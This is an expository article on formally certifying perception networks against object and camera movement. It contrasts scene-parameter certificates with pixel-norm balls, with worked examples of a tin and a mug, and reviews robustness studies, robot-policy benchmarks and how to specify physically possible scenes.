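# Certified robustness of perception networks when objects and cameras move

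## What a robustness certificate says

A perception network is a neural network that takes a camera image and returns a description of the scene. The form of the description depends on the type of network. A classifier returns one label for the whole image, such as "mug". A detector returns a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. A keypoint network returns the pixel positions of chosen points on an object, such as the corners of a carton. A pose estimator returns an object's position and orientation, described by three coordinates and three angles. *Perception with Guarantees* (Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff, 2026) uses the same six numbers to place a camera relative to a stop sign or a runway marking.

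Networks of all these kinds can go wrong on images that differ very little from images they handle well. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) point out in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* that the possible inputs are effectively infinite, so testing can cover only some of them. A robustness certificate is a guarantee that the network's output meets a stated requirement on every image in a stated set, including images that nobody has taken. Most work on such guarantees has used sets of small changes to pixel values, according to Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*. In a kitchen or a warehouse, the image usually changes because an object or the camera moves, as when somebody slides a tin or a camera bracket sags, and thousands of pixels change together.

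### A tin, a mug and a camera

A tin 10 cm wide and a mug 8 cm wide stand on a table, 1 m from a camera with a focal length of 800 pixels. In the pinhole camera model, a point $X$ metres to the side of the camera's axis and $Z$ metres in front of the camera appears $800 \cdot X/Z$ pixels from the image centre. If both objects are treated as flat shapes facing the camera, the tin's image is 80 pixels wide and the mug's is 64. Moving the tin 1 cm sideways shifts its image by 8 pixels. Moving it 1 cm further away narrows its image by only 0.8 pixels, from 80 to 79.2, so depth is much harder to recover than sideways position.

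The numbers that may vary in a scene are its scene parameters, written $\theta$. An image model $g$ turns them into an image; it may be a formula like the one above, a renderer or a learned generator. The network $f$ then turns the image into an output:

$$\theta \;\rightarrow\; g(\theta) \;\rightarrow\; f(g(\theta))$$

Suppose only the tin moves, by up to 10 mm either way. Then $\theta$ is a single number, the set $\Theta$ of allowed values is the interval from −10 to 10 mm, and the image set contains every image $g$ produces over that interval. If the camera can also move, $\theta$ gains six more numbers.

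### The formal statement

A certificate over scene parameters has this form:

$$\text{for every } \theta \in \Theta: \quad f(g(\theta)) \in Y(\theta)$$

Here $Y(\theta)$ is the set of acceptable outputs for the scene $\theta$. The more familiar pixel-norm certificate starts from one image $x_0$ and has no scene in it:

$$\text{for every } x \text{ with } \|x - x_0\|_p \le \epsilon: \quad f(x) \in Y$$

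The images in the second formula form a pixel-norm ball. With $p = \infty$, the common choice, each pixel may change by up to $\epsilon$ independently of the others. For classification, Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, formulate certification as minimising the true label's score minus a rival label's score over all images in the ball. If this minimum is positive for every rival, the network is certifiably robust at $x_0$.

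The requirement depends on the task. For a classifier, $Y$ can be the same for every $\theta$, requiring the score for "tin" to beat all other scores wherever the tin stands. For detection, there are more ways to define the requirement. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a detection benchmark in which the network passes if at least one box still predicts the same object with a confidence above a threshold. The description sets no explicit limit on how far the box may drift, which would matter a good deal if the box were used to guide a gripper.

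In pose estimation, the correct output changes with the scene, so the requirement must include $\theta$. If the application tolerates an error of 5 mm, the certificate for the tin guarantees that $|f(g(\theta)) - \theta| \le 5$ mm for every $\theta$ in $\Theta$. Verification software does not always accept a requirement that relates the output to the input. For an aircraft-taxiing benchmark in the same competition, the proposers had to add a connection that carries the input through to the network's output, because the file format could not express this relation.

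A network can be certified robust and still be wrong. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, defines robustness as giving the changed image the same label as the original. A classifier that answers "tin" to every image meets that requirement. Under the analogous definition, so does a pose estimator whose answer for a shifted tin always stays close to its answer for the original, even if both answers are 3 cm off. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by including the true label in their definition. Albarghouthi also reports that he and others in the field consider specification harder than verification. The tin example supports this view, because the certificate's usefulness depends on $\Theta$, $g$ and $Y$, and a person has to choose all three before any prover starts.

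### Proved, refuted, undecided

A verifier is a program that takes a network, a set of inputs and a requirement on the network's output. It either proves that the requirement holds for the whole set, finds a counterexample (an input in the set for which the output breaks the requirement), or stops without an answer because it ran out of time or its approximations were too coarse.

The terms "sound" and "complete" describe how far to trust these verdicts, though authors define them slightly differently. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) calls a verifier sound if all its proofs are valid and all its counterexamples genuine, and complete if it always produces a proof or a counterexample in finite time. Liu and colleagues call a solver sound if only its positive verdicts are reliable, meaning that any property it reports as holding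 does hold. Under their definition, a sound but incomplete solver may report a true property as "violated" because it overestimates the set of possible outputs. A reader who learns that a network "failed verification" should therefore ask whether anyone has found an image that violates the property. Without one, as Li and colleagues note, the network may be fragile or the method may be too loose.

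The exact problem is NP-complete, so the worst-case running time of a complete method can grow exponentially with the size of the network. The proposer of one benchmark in the 2026 competition ran the leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, on 60,000 robustness questions about six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question. It left 2,994 questions, about 5%, undecided, although the classifiers were trained with a method meant to make verification easier.

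A soundness proof covers a verifier's algorithm, but the program that implements it can still have bugs. The competition therefore deducts 150 points for an incorrect result, while a correct proof or counterexample earns 10 and an undecided case earns none. In the main track, the organisers recorded at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample for eight of the thirteen tools. The counts ranged from 955 for Agate, an early prototype, to one for α,β-CROWN, which solved 3,164 instances. NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, had 94.

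Many verification algorithms assume real-number arithmetic, but the network runs in finite precision, so rounding can make a verdict very close to the boundary change with the software version. The 2026 rules fix one reference version and require a counterexample to lie exactly inside the input set. A counterexample that violates the output requirement only within a tolerance of $10^{-4}$ still earns its points but cannot overturn another tool's proof.

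A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. There is no equally simple check for a proof, and the organisers have a long-term goal of having proofs that a second program can check.

### Interval bounds on a small network

The cheapest way to prove anything about a whole set of inputs is interval arithmetic: replace each number in the computation by a lower and an upper bound, and push the bounds through the network layer by layer. Albarghouthi works through a network with two inputs and one ReLU, the operation that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. The network computes

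$$f(x_1, x_2) = \max(0,\; 2x_1 + x_2), \qquad x_1 \in [0,1],\; x_2 \in [2,3]$$

The smallest possible sum is $2 \cdot 0 + 2 = 2$ and the largest is $2 \cdot 1 + 3 = 5$. Both are positive, so the ReLU changes nothing and the output lies in $[2, 5]$. (If $x_2$ ranged over $[-3, 1]$, the sum would lie in $[-3, 3]$ and the ReLU would cut this to $[0, 3]$.) These two evaluations prove that the requirement "output at least 1" holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in the range. The requirement "output at most 4.5" fails, because the input $(1, 3)$ gives an output of 5.

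Now suppose the two inputs are the brightnesses, in arbitrary units, of two pixels at the edge of the tin. As the tin slides, one pixel brightens and the other darkens, with $x_1 = \theta$ and $x_2 = 3 - \theta$ for $\theta$ between 0 and 1. Each pixel still covers the same range as before, but the sum is now $2\theta + 3 - \theta = 3 + \theta$, so the true output stays in $[3, 4]$ and "output at most 4.5" holds in every scene. The input $(1, 3)$ is a counterexample in the box of pixel values, but it can't occur in the scene because no position of the tin makes both pixels reach their maximum brightness at once.

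If a proof covers a set containing every image the scene can produce, it also holds for the scene, but a counterexample from that larger set may be an image the scene cannot produce. MetaRoom, the competition's camera-motion benchmark, gives verifiers such a larger set, defined by a lower and an upper bound for every pixel. The bounds cover camera movements of only about a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree.

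Cutting $\Theta$ into cells recovers some of the precision lost by using a single box. For $\theta$ between 0 and 0.5, the pixels lie in $[0, 0.5]$ and $[2.5, 3]$, and interval arithmetic bounds the output by $[2.5, 4]$. For $\theta$ between 0.5 and 1, they lie in $[0.5, 1]$ and $[2, 2.5]$, and the bound is $[3, 4.5]$. The output is therefore at most 4.5 in both cells, which proves the scene requirement that the single box left undecided. Further cuts bring the upper bound down towards the true maximum of 4. This takes little computation with one parameter, but cutting each of six camera parameters into ten pieces produces a million cells.

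The bounds are loose because interval arithmetic does not track how quantities depend on each other. Albarghouthi's simplest example is a network that adds $x$ to $-x$. The output is always 0, but for $x$ in $[0, 1]$ interval arithmetic returns $[-1, 1]$. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) proves that no feed-forward ReLU network can be completely provably robust by interval analysis on a certain one-dimensional dataset of three points. Tighter methods bound each quantity with linear functions of the input instead of constants, which preserves part of the dependence.

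### A proof, a statistical guarantee and a passed test

Suppose an engineer places the tin at 1,000 random positions within its 20 mm range and the pose estimate is good enough every time. As a test, this shows that the network works at those 1,000 positions. In *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024) distinguish such testing from verification, in which they include both formal proofs and statistical methods.

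If the positions were drawn independently from a stated distribution, the same trials support a statistical guarantee that, with 95% confidence, fewer than 0.3% of positions drawn that way cause a failure. The network could still fail in a small region. For example, if it failed on a strip 0.01 mm wide, 1,000 uniform draws would miss the strip about 61% of the time. A proof over the whole interval would rule out any such strip.

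Statistical guarantees also differ in what is random. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) studies networks that steer a robot from camera images, and it treats the scenes as random. For each starting situation, the evaluation draws one camera displacement from a six-dimensional box and fixes it before reading any model output. A guarantee over such scenes might hold for 99.9% of them. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) lists randomised smoothing as the source of probabilistic certificates. This method adds random noise to the image, and its guarantee covers every image in the ball but has a small chance, such as 0.1%, of being wrong.

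### Two errors in the estimated configuration

One meaning of "the error in the estimated configuration" is the network's output error. If a tin is at 0 mm and the network reports 4 mm, the error is 4 mm. A pose certificate bounds this error. In their work on pose estimation, Ladner and colleagues bound it from the other direction, starting from a single image and computing a set of poses guaranteed to contain the true one.

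Another source of error is the measurement of the scene the certificate is built around. An engineer records a tin's position as 0 mm, using a ruler accurate to 3 mm, and certifies the range from −10 to 10 mm. The true position then lies inside the range, with at least 7 mm left for actual movement in either direction. If the record were wrong by 15 mm, the true position would be outside the range and the certificate would not apply to it, however accurate the network. Durand and colleagues handle this kind of error by including it in the uncertain parameters $\Theta$. In their road-sign example, these include the location of the sign as well as the pose of the camera.

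The two can add up, depending on whether the requirement compares the network's answer with the true $\theta$ or with the recorded position. If it uses the true $\theta$, a 5 mm certificate limits the true error to 5 mm for every scene in the range. If it uses the recorded position, a 3 mm recording error raises that limit to 8 mm. A small measurement error can also cause a large output error. Suppose the mug is 8.1 cm wide but the model assumes 8.0 cm. Its image is 64.8 pixels wide, and a network that infers depth from apparent width will put the mug about 12 mm too close to the camera. A certificate computed with the 8.0 cm mug would not cover that image unless $\Theta$ also allowed for the uncertain width.

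## Why a limit on pixel changes does not describe a moved object

Suppose the tin has a uniform brightness of 0.8 and the table around it a uniform 0.2, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). With the camera 1 m away, moving the tin 1.25 mm sideways shifts its image by one pixel. One column of pixels brightens from 0.2 to 0.8 at the tin's leading edge, and one column darkens from 0.8 to 0.2 at its trailing edge. The rest of the image stays the same.

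Cameras usually store brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers often give the radius of a pixel-norm ball in the same units. If the ball allows no pixel to change by more than 8/255, or about 0.031, then the change of 0.6, or 153/255, at the tin's edges is about 19 times the radius.

Shifts of less than a pixel change the image less, because a pixel that straddles the edge records a mixture of tin and table. If the mixture is linear, a shift of $s$ pixels changes an edge pixel by $0.6s$. The image stays inside the ball only if

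$$0.6\,s \le \frac{8}{255}, \quad \text{so} \quad s \le 0.052 \text{ pixels, or about } 0.065 \text{ mm}$$

That is less than the thickness of a sheet of printer paper. The limit is similarly tight for camera movement. Turning the camera by 0.07 degrees moves the image by about one pixel, so the ball contains only turns below about 0.004 degrees. Blur allows slightly larger movements. If defocus spreads each edge evenly over 20 pixels, a one-pixel shift changes each of those pixels by 0.03, which is just within the limit, but a 10 mm shift would still change some of them by 0.24.

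Limiting the Euclidean distance between two images gives much the same result. This distance is the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. If the tin's image is 100 pixels tall, a one-pixel shift changes 200 pixels by 0.6 each, giving a distance of about 8.5. A limit of 0.5 allows shifts of up to about 0.07 mm.

A radius also cannot be converted into millimetres of movement. Under the maximum norm, the tin's image is 0.6 away from the original after a shift of either 1.25 mm or 50 mm. The Euclidean distance grows only with the square root of the shift, and it stops growing once the tin's old and new positions no longer overlap.

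### Enlarging the ball

A ball of radius 0.6 contains the images of both the shifted tin and the bare table, since lowering every tin pixel by 0.6 turns it into a table pixel. For any plain object on a plain background, a one-pixel shift changes the edge pixels by the full contrast between the two, so a ball large enough to contain the shifted image also contains the image with the object erased.

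The problem already arises at half that radius. Lowering the tin's pixels by 0.3 and raising the table's by 0.3 makes the whole image a uniform grey of 0.5. If the mug also has a brightness of 0.8, the same grey image lies within 0.3 of the mug's photograph. A classifier gives the grey image only one label, so no classifier, however it is trained or verified, can be certified at radius 0.3 to answer "tin" around the tin's photograph and "mug" around the mug's.

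Most of the other images in such a ball are speckle, with each pixel set independently, and no arrangement of a tin on a table produces them. Durand and colleagues argue more generally that a large enough ball might contain the images from a moved camera, but that the resulting bounds are too loose to prove robustness because the ball does not capture the constraints linking the pixels in those images.

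Fitting a separate range to each pixel works better but can also fail. When the tin slides by up to 10 mm either way, each of its edges sweeps a band 16 pixels wide, and all pixels outside the two bands stay fixed. But if the pixels within the bands can vary independently, both edges can move inwards at once. The narrowest object in this set of images is then 80 − 16 = 64 pixels wide, the same width as the mug. If the mug is also as tall and as bright as the tin, the set contains an image of the mug, so a classifier that tells the two apart must fail verification. Splitting the range of positions in half removes this particular counterexample, because the narrowest object in either half is 72 pixels wide.

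### Robustness to altered and to new photographs

A network may handle every position of the tin well even though its pixel-norm certificate covers almost none of them. Training a network to resist pixel changes may also make it better at handling physical changes, in which case the radius would still be a useful indicator, but this has to be tested empirically.

In the largest comparison described here, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) evaluated 204 classifiers for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, under 213 conditions. Some conditions altered images with noise, blur, simulated weather or adversarial attacks, which search a pixel-norm ball for a change that causes an error. Others used new, unaltered photographs, such as those in ImageNetV2, which was made to reproduce the original test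 set, and ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes.

A network that is more accurate on the original test set is usually more accurate on the new photographs as well, whether or not anybody trained it for robustness. To separate the two effects, Taori and colleagues fitted a curve $\beta$ to the results of ordinary networks. It predicts the accuracy on the new test set from the accuracy on the original one. The effective robustness of a network $f$ is what remains:

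$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{original}}(f))$$

If ordinary networks with 80% accuracy on the original set typically reach 70% on the new one, a network that scores 80% on the original and 75% on the new one has an effective robustness of 5 points.

They then checked whether robustness to altered images correlates with effective robustness on new photographs. The table gives the correlation coefficients, where 1 means a perfect linear relation and 0 means none. Its last two rows use single frames from two video collections.

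| New photographs | Noise, blur and other corruptions | Adversarial attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, single frames | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust, single frames | 0.52 | 0.36 |

The adversarial-attack column is the closest to pixel-norm certificates, and the relation there is weak in every row and slightly negative in two. The relation is stronger in the video results for corruptions, and Taori and colleagues have no firm explanation for this. They also warn that their averages do not rule out that a specific alteration predicts natural behaviour well.

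A separate test on the video collections is closer to measuring the effect of small physical movements. It compares a network's accuracy on a chosen frame with its accuracy on the worst frame among the neighbouring 20. The networks trained against pixel attacks showed effective robustness on this test, averaging 6.7 points on one collection and 4.9 on the other. However, that training also made them less accurate overall. Among the versions of ResNet-50 that Taori and colleagues compared, the robustly trained ones averaged 8.5 points lower than the ordinary one on the worst frames of the first collection, and 0.7 points lower on those of the second.

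Pixel robustness helped more clearly on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects. One network trained against attacks had 22.7 points of effective robustness there and was also 5.7 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart. Across the study, only training on larger and more varied data helped on several kinds of new photographs, and the gains were small and inconsistent.

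The networks date from 2020 or earlier, the task is labelling, and the robustness scores come from attacks instead of certificates.

### Certified radii in unfamiliar domains

Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, did use certificates. Their main dataset, PACS, contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same classes of object. They trained networks on three styles, then used randomised smoothing to compute a certified radius for each image in the fourth. With 100,000 noisy samples per image, each radius had at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. For pixel changes, the average certified radius of a ResNet-50 was only about 6% smaller in the unfamiliar style.

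This is encouraging for pixel robustness, but the certificates did not carry over from one style to another. Alhamoud and colleagues computed a new ball around each new image. The 6% is therefore a comparison of the sizes of balls around cartoons and photographs, and no ball reaches from one to the other. Similarly, a network could have equally large radii around photographs of the tin at 0 mm and 10 mm while the positions in between remain uncovered.

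They also certified five geometric deformations, including rotation, translation and scaling, and much of the robustness again persisted in the new style. But these deformations act on the whole picture. Translating it moves the table together with the tin, which resembles a slight turn of the camera more than a tin sliding across a table.

The 6% figure also depends on the data. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network labels correctly and with a certified radius of at least a given size. When the team trained on tissue images from four hospitals and tested on images from a fifth, certified accuracy dropped four times as much as it had on PACS. Visual similarity did not predict the size of the loss. Photographs were the style least similar to the training images by the team's measure, yet their radii for translation were slightly larger than those for the training styles.

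TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife pictures from camera traps at different sites, is probably the most relevant of their datasets for a moved camera. The team tested it only with attacks. With a radius of 2/255, which in the running example would allow the tin to move about 0.016 mm, a robustly trained network kept 53% accuracy under attack at the familiar sites and 4% at the new one. Without any attack, its accuracy fell from 72% at the familiar sites to 28% at the new one, where an ordinary network reached 44%. Training for pixel robustness had therefore made the network worse at coping with the change of site.

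### Small shifts and unusual poses

Researchers have also moved the objects or the picture. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) applied a fixed one-pixel change to images, without searching for a harmful one, and fooled the networks of that period about 30% of the time. Larger training sets have not removed this sensitivity. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) used a one-pixel shift to simulate a subtle change in camera orientation, and it significantly altered the internal representation of about 40% of test images in open-CLIP and DINO-v2, two widely used image encoders. They reduced the rate at which such a shift fools a network to below 5%, but accuracy fell by about one percentage point.

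In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered 30 three-dimensional models of vehicles and street objects in random positions and orientations. The classifier Inception-v3 labelled 83% of the renderings correctly when the objects stood in ordinary poses. Over all sampled poses, it labelled the median object correctly only 3.09% of the time. Those poses included buses floating upside down, so the second result is a poor estimate of how often a network would fail on a road.

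For small movements, a more useful measurement from the same study is the smallest change that caused an error when Alcorn and colleagues started from poses the network got right and varied one parameter at a time. Typical values were a horizontal shift of 2 pixels, a rotation of about 8 degrees and a 5.4% change in the area of the object's bounding box. For the tin at 1 m, the shift would correspond to moving it 2.5 mm sideways, and the area change to moving it about 27 mm in depth. Training on the difficult poses cut the error rate on the same objects from 99.7% to 6.7%, but the rate on other objects of the same classes was still 89.2%.

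Networks had improved by 2022 but still recognized objects less accurately in unusual poses. Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, tested 38 networks on renderings of 17 objects. Accuracy fell by 29.5 points on average when the objects were no longer upright. The best network, trained on 300 million images, lost 14.5 points. Average accuracy on footage of real objects, filmed by people walking around them, was only 5.2 points lower than on a set of mostly ordinary views. Views that occur in practice may therefore be much easier than the full range a renderer can produce.

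Recent networks still have trouble with a changed viewpoint. In *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025), image encoders including DINOv3 typically performed worse as the camera moved further from the reference views. *PROGRESSLM* (2026) tested whether vision-language models could judge how far a task had progressed, and most did substantially worse when the reference images came from another viewpoint.

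### Robots with moved cameras and moved objects

Robot benchmarks now compare how policies handle image noise, camera movement and object movement. A policy is a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs the robot's movements. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varies seven factors, one at a time, in a set of simulated tabletop tasks. Its definition of sensor noise includes blur and other photometric distortions. The camera changes are large: the camera moves to as much as twice its original distance, moves at least 15 degrees around the scene, or turns by 2 to 10 degrees. With the running example's camera, a 2-degree turn shifts the image by 28 pixels. The layout changes either add unfamiliar objects or move the target object.

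The table shows the percentage of tasks completed by five of the ten policies they tested.

| Policy | Unchanged | Sensor noise | Camera | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 76.7 | 59.7 | 77.1 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 79.4 | 15.8 | 70.4 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 75.8 | 66.4 | 70.3 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 25.3 | 4.3 | 34.3 |
| Nora | 87.9 | 17.6 | 4.0 | 63.9 |

Policies that succeed under noise also tend to succeed under movement. Across all ten policies, success under noise has a correlation of 0.84 with success under camera changes and 0.83 with success under layout changes. These correlations are much higher than those of Taori and colleagues, but are not adjusted for success on the unchanged tasks. Some of the correlation probably also comes from hardware, because three of the weakest policies use only an external camera, with no second camera on the robot's wrist.

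Among the policies that handle noise well, the noise score is a poor guide to performance under camera changes. Five of the ten policies succeed in more than 70% of the noisy tasks, and of these five, π0 has the highest success rate under noise and the lowest under camera changes. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a more extreme case. One policy completed 88.1% of tasks under sensor noise, the highest of fourteen policies, but only 9.8% with a changed camera and 67.3% with a changed layout.

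These percentages do not show that camera movement is inherently harder than noise, because the benchmark's designers chose the severity of each. Comparing two kinds of change within the layout tests is more informative. Fei and colleagues found that adding unfamiliar objects to the scene reduced several policies' performance only slightly, but moving the target made them fail much more often. They conclude that the policies had partly memorised where objects usually are.

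Training can repair some of this. When Fei and colleagues further trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs in varied scenes, its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with changed cameras, but only from 68.7% to 77.6% with changed layouts. According to *DIVA* (2026), the usual protocol allows training only on the standard scenes and runs each of the 10,030 test variants once.

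Results from 2026 are still uneven. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) tests a policy that expresses its movements relative to what it currently observes instead of in fixed room coordinates. The paper reports scores of 84.0% under noise, 69.7% under camera changes and 82.1% under layout changes. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports a higher overall score of 87.8%, but only 60.9% under camera changes and 58.4% under layout changes. Noise, camera and layout each have more than 1,500 variants, so chance accounts for only a few points of these differences.

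Task success depends on control as well as perception. A robot can locate the tin correctly and still drop it, or misjudge its position by 5 mm and still grasp it. Researchers would have to measure certified robustness and pose error on the same networks to find out whether the first predicts the second.

### What pixel norms are good for

Some real disturbances do fit a pixel-norm ball. If sensor noise has a standard deviation of 1/255, it leaves a ball of radius 8/255 only when some pixel deviates by more than eight standard deviations, which practically never happens. Durand and colleagues say a ball can also capture small changes in hue and brightness. An attacker who can alter the image file is not limited to changes that a scene could produce, and Taori and colleagues stress that adversarial examples are a real security problem even if they relate only weakly to natural changes.

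Pixel norms also make methods easy to compare. A radius of 8/255 around a given photograph defines the same set of images in every laboratory, and nobody needs to know the shape of the tin or the position of the lamp. A certificate over scene parameters depends on an image model, so two groups with different renderers may get different results for nominally the same movement of the tin.

Scene certification also reuses the software written for pixel norms. Bound propagation needs only a description of the possible inputs, so the algorithm works the same way whether the pixel ranges come from a fixed radius or from a sliding tin. Durand and colleagues compute bounds on each pixel as linear functions of the camera's movement and pass them to VENUS, an existing verifier that they adapted to accept them. Where no geometric formula is available, a learned generator can supply the set of images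 instead.

The two kinds of set can also be combined. The images of a moving tin seen through a noisy sensor are

$$\{\, g(\theta) + \delta \;:\; \theta \in \Theta,\; \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon \,\}$$

Here $\theta$ describes the tin's position and $\delta$ describes the noise. With $\epsilon = 2/255$, the noise widens a pixel's range by less than 0.01 at each end, while the 10 mm slide can change an edge pixel's value to anything between 0.2 and 0.8.

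## Specifying and generating physically possible scenes

A certificate over scene parameters needs a set $\Theta$ of permitted scenes. When only the tin slides, $\Theta$ is an interval. Once the mug can move too, some combinations of parameter values describe impossible scenes, such as the mug being inside a solid tin. Whoever writes the specification has to decide how to handle these combinations.

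### Writing down the permitted scenes

The pose of a rigid object is described by six numbers, so the tin, the mug and the camera need eighteen. A specification usually starts with a range for each number that can vary. For example, the centre of the tin may lie anywhere in a 40 by 40 cm area of the table, and the camera may sit up to 5 mm from its intended position and turn by up to 1 degree about each axis. Separate ranges form a box, which is the easiest kind of set to give a verifier. Three angles are convenient for describing small turns. Some software instead stores a rotation as a matrix of nine numbers, but most matrices in a box around a rotation matrix are not rotations and would stretch or skew the tin.

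Besides respecting the ranges, the scene should be physically feasible, meaning that no solid objects overlap and every object can rest where it is. Scene generators often express overlap through the signed distance $d(i,j)$ between objects $i$ and $j$. This is the width of the gap if they are apart, zero if they touch and negative if they overlap, so avoiding overlap requires $d(i,j) \ge 0$ for every pair.

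A supporting surface fixes some of an object's pose parameters exactly. An upright tin on the table has its base at table height and no tilt, which leaves two position coordinates and a rotation about the vertical axis. If a box let the tin's height vary by a millimetre either way, almost all the scenes in it would have the tin floating above the table or sinking into it. It is better to leave height and tilt out of $\theta$ and compute them from the table. If the tin and the mug are plain cylinders, rotating them about the vertical axis doesn't change the scene, so two position coordinates for each are enough, four numbers in total.

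Software that checks whether objects are supported has to allow some tolerance. *STABLE* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a system that generates tabletop scenes, counts an object as floating if the gap beneath it exceeds 0.05 cm. A gap of that size spans 0.4 pixels in the running example's image when the camera is 1 m away. Raising the tin by that much changes the pixels along its top edge by 0.24, or about 61/255, so two scenes that both pass the test can give noticeably different images.

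An object can also touch its support and still fall. On a level surface, it stays upright only if its centre of mass lies above the convex hull of its contact points, which is the area that a rubber band stretched around those points would enclose. *PhyScensis* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), another scene generator, uses this test to find places where an object can stand. By this test, the tin could extend almost 5 cm past the edge of the table, and the mug could stand on top of the tin if their centres were less than 5 cm apart horizontally.

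Visibility depends on the camera as well as the objects. Suppose the mug stands 20 cm behind the tin, where its image is 53 pixels wide and the tin's is 80. The tin hides the mug completely if the mug's centre is within 2 cm of the camera's axis. For at least half of the mug's width to be visible, its centre must be at least 6 cm to the left or right of the axis. Nachmias, Fried and Shamir (2022), in *Prediction of Scene Plausibility*, enforced visibility by trial and error. They picked a random camera position above the objects of interest and moved the camera straight towards them until a check showed they were in the frame. Other furniture still blocked most of the view in a few images.

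The same study separates impossible scenes from improbable ones. Nachmias and colleagues changed objects in six ways to create implausible pictures of rooms. Lifting an object into the air or pushing it into another gives an impossible scene, while putting a plate on the floor or turning a chair upside down gives one that is only unlikely. A specification can exclude impossible scenes and still cover everything that could happen, but excluding unlikely ones narrows the guarantee. If $\Theta$ contains only upright mugs, the certificate doesn't apply to a mug left upside down to dry.

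### A set with a hole in it

Seen from above, the tin is a disc with a radius of 5 cm and the mug, without its handle, a disc with a radius of 4 cm. If both stand on the table, their centres $p_T$ and $p_M$ must satisfy

$$\|p_T - p_M\| \ge 9 \text{ cm}$$

A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The set of physically possible scenes is not convex. In one possible scene, the tin is 5 cm left of the middle of the table and the mug is 5 cm right of it, so their centres are 10 cm apart. Swapping the two objects gives another possible scene. Halfway between these scenes, both objects are in the middle of the table, occupying the same space. Any convex set that contains both scenes, including any box, therefore also contains this impossible one.

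The hole is fairly large: for a given position of the tin, it is a circle of radius 9 cm, with an area of about 254 cm², in which the mug's centre may not lie. If both centres are uniformly random in the 40 by 40 cm area, the objects overlap in about 254/1600, or 16%, of placements. The exact figure is 13%, because part of the circle lies outside the area when the tin is near an edge. Ten objects form 45 pairs, and if each pair independently had a 13% chance of overlapping, only about one placement in 500 would be free of collisions.

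Requiring the mug to be visible splits the set again, because a mug behind the tin must stand far enough to the left or right to be seen. Allowing the mug to stand on the tin adds a separate piece, since it can't slide there from the table without passing through positions where it has no support.

### What a verifier can do with the set

The simplest option is to ignore the hole and try to prove the requirement for the whole box, including the impossible scenes. This needs no collision check but, as with separate pixel ranges, the proof may fail because of cases that can't occur. For example, when the mug's centre is within 1 cm of the tin's, the mug is entirely inside the tin (assuming it is no taller), so the camera image is the same wherever the mug stands in that 2 cm-wide circle. No single position estimate is within 5 mm of every point in the circle, so a pose certificate with a 5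 mm tolerance fails for every possible network.

A verifier can avoid this by covering the range with smaller boxes and discarding those that contain only overlapping placements. Suppose each coordinate is cut into 2 cm pieces, which gives $20^4 = 160{,}000$ cells. For each cell, the shortest and longest possible distances between the two centres decide the case:

| Distance between centres | Number of cells | Share |
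|---|---|---|
| Always at least 9 cm | 126,720 | 79.2% |
| Always below 9 cm | 12,780 | 8.0% |
| Below 9 cm in part of the cell | 20,500 | 12.8% |

The verifier can skip the 12,780 cells in the middle row. It must keep the mixed cells, and a proof for a mixed cell covers some impossible scenes as well as the possible ones. If the proof fails at a particular $\theta$, the distance between the centres there is easy to compute. If that distance is below 9 cm, the failure is in an impossible scene, and splitting the cell further may remove it. However, halving the cell width multiplies the number of cells by 16.

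Discarding a cell because the scene at its centre is impossible would be unsafe. In many mixed cells, objects overlap in the scene at the centre but a scene in a corner is possible, and the final guarantee would silently omit that possible scene. Similarly, a physics simulation can show that one arrangement falls over, but showing that every arrangement in the cell does requires a bound that holds throughout the cell.

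For verifiers that accept linear constraints on the scene parameters, four convex pieces can replace the grid, with the mug at least 9 cm to the left of the tin, to the right, in front or behind. Every placement in these pieces is possible, but they omit possible diagonal placements whose offsets along both axes are below 9 cm, about 3% of all placements. Reducing the limit from 9 cm to $9/\sqrt{2}$ cm, rounded down to 6.36 cm, includes every possible placement but also admits overlapping ones, about 4% of the total. Only these larger pieces support a certificate for all possible placements.

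### How Steerable Scene Generation makes a scene

Writing ranges by hand is manageable for two objects but laborious for a table set with dozens. *Steerable Scene Generation with Post Training and Inference-Time Search* (Pfaff, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained to generate such scenes for robot simulation. Each scene is a list of objects from a fixed library, each with a position and orientation.

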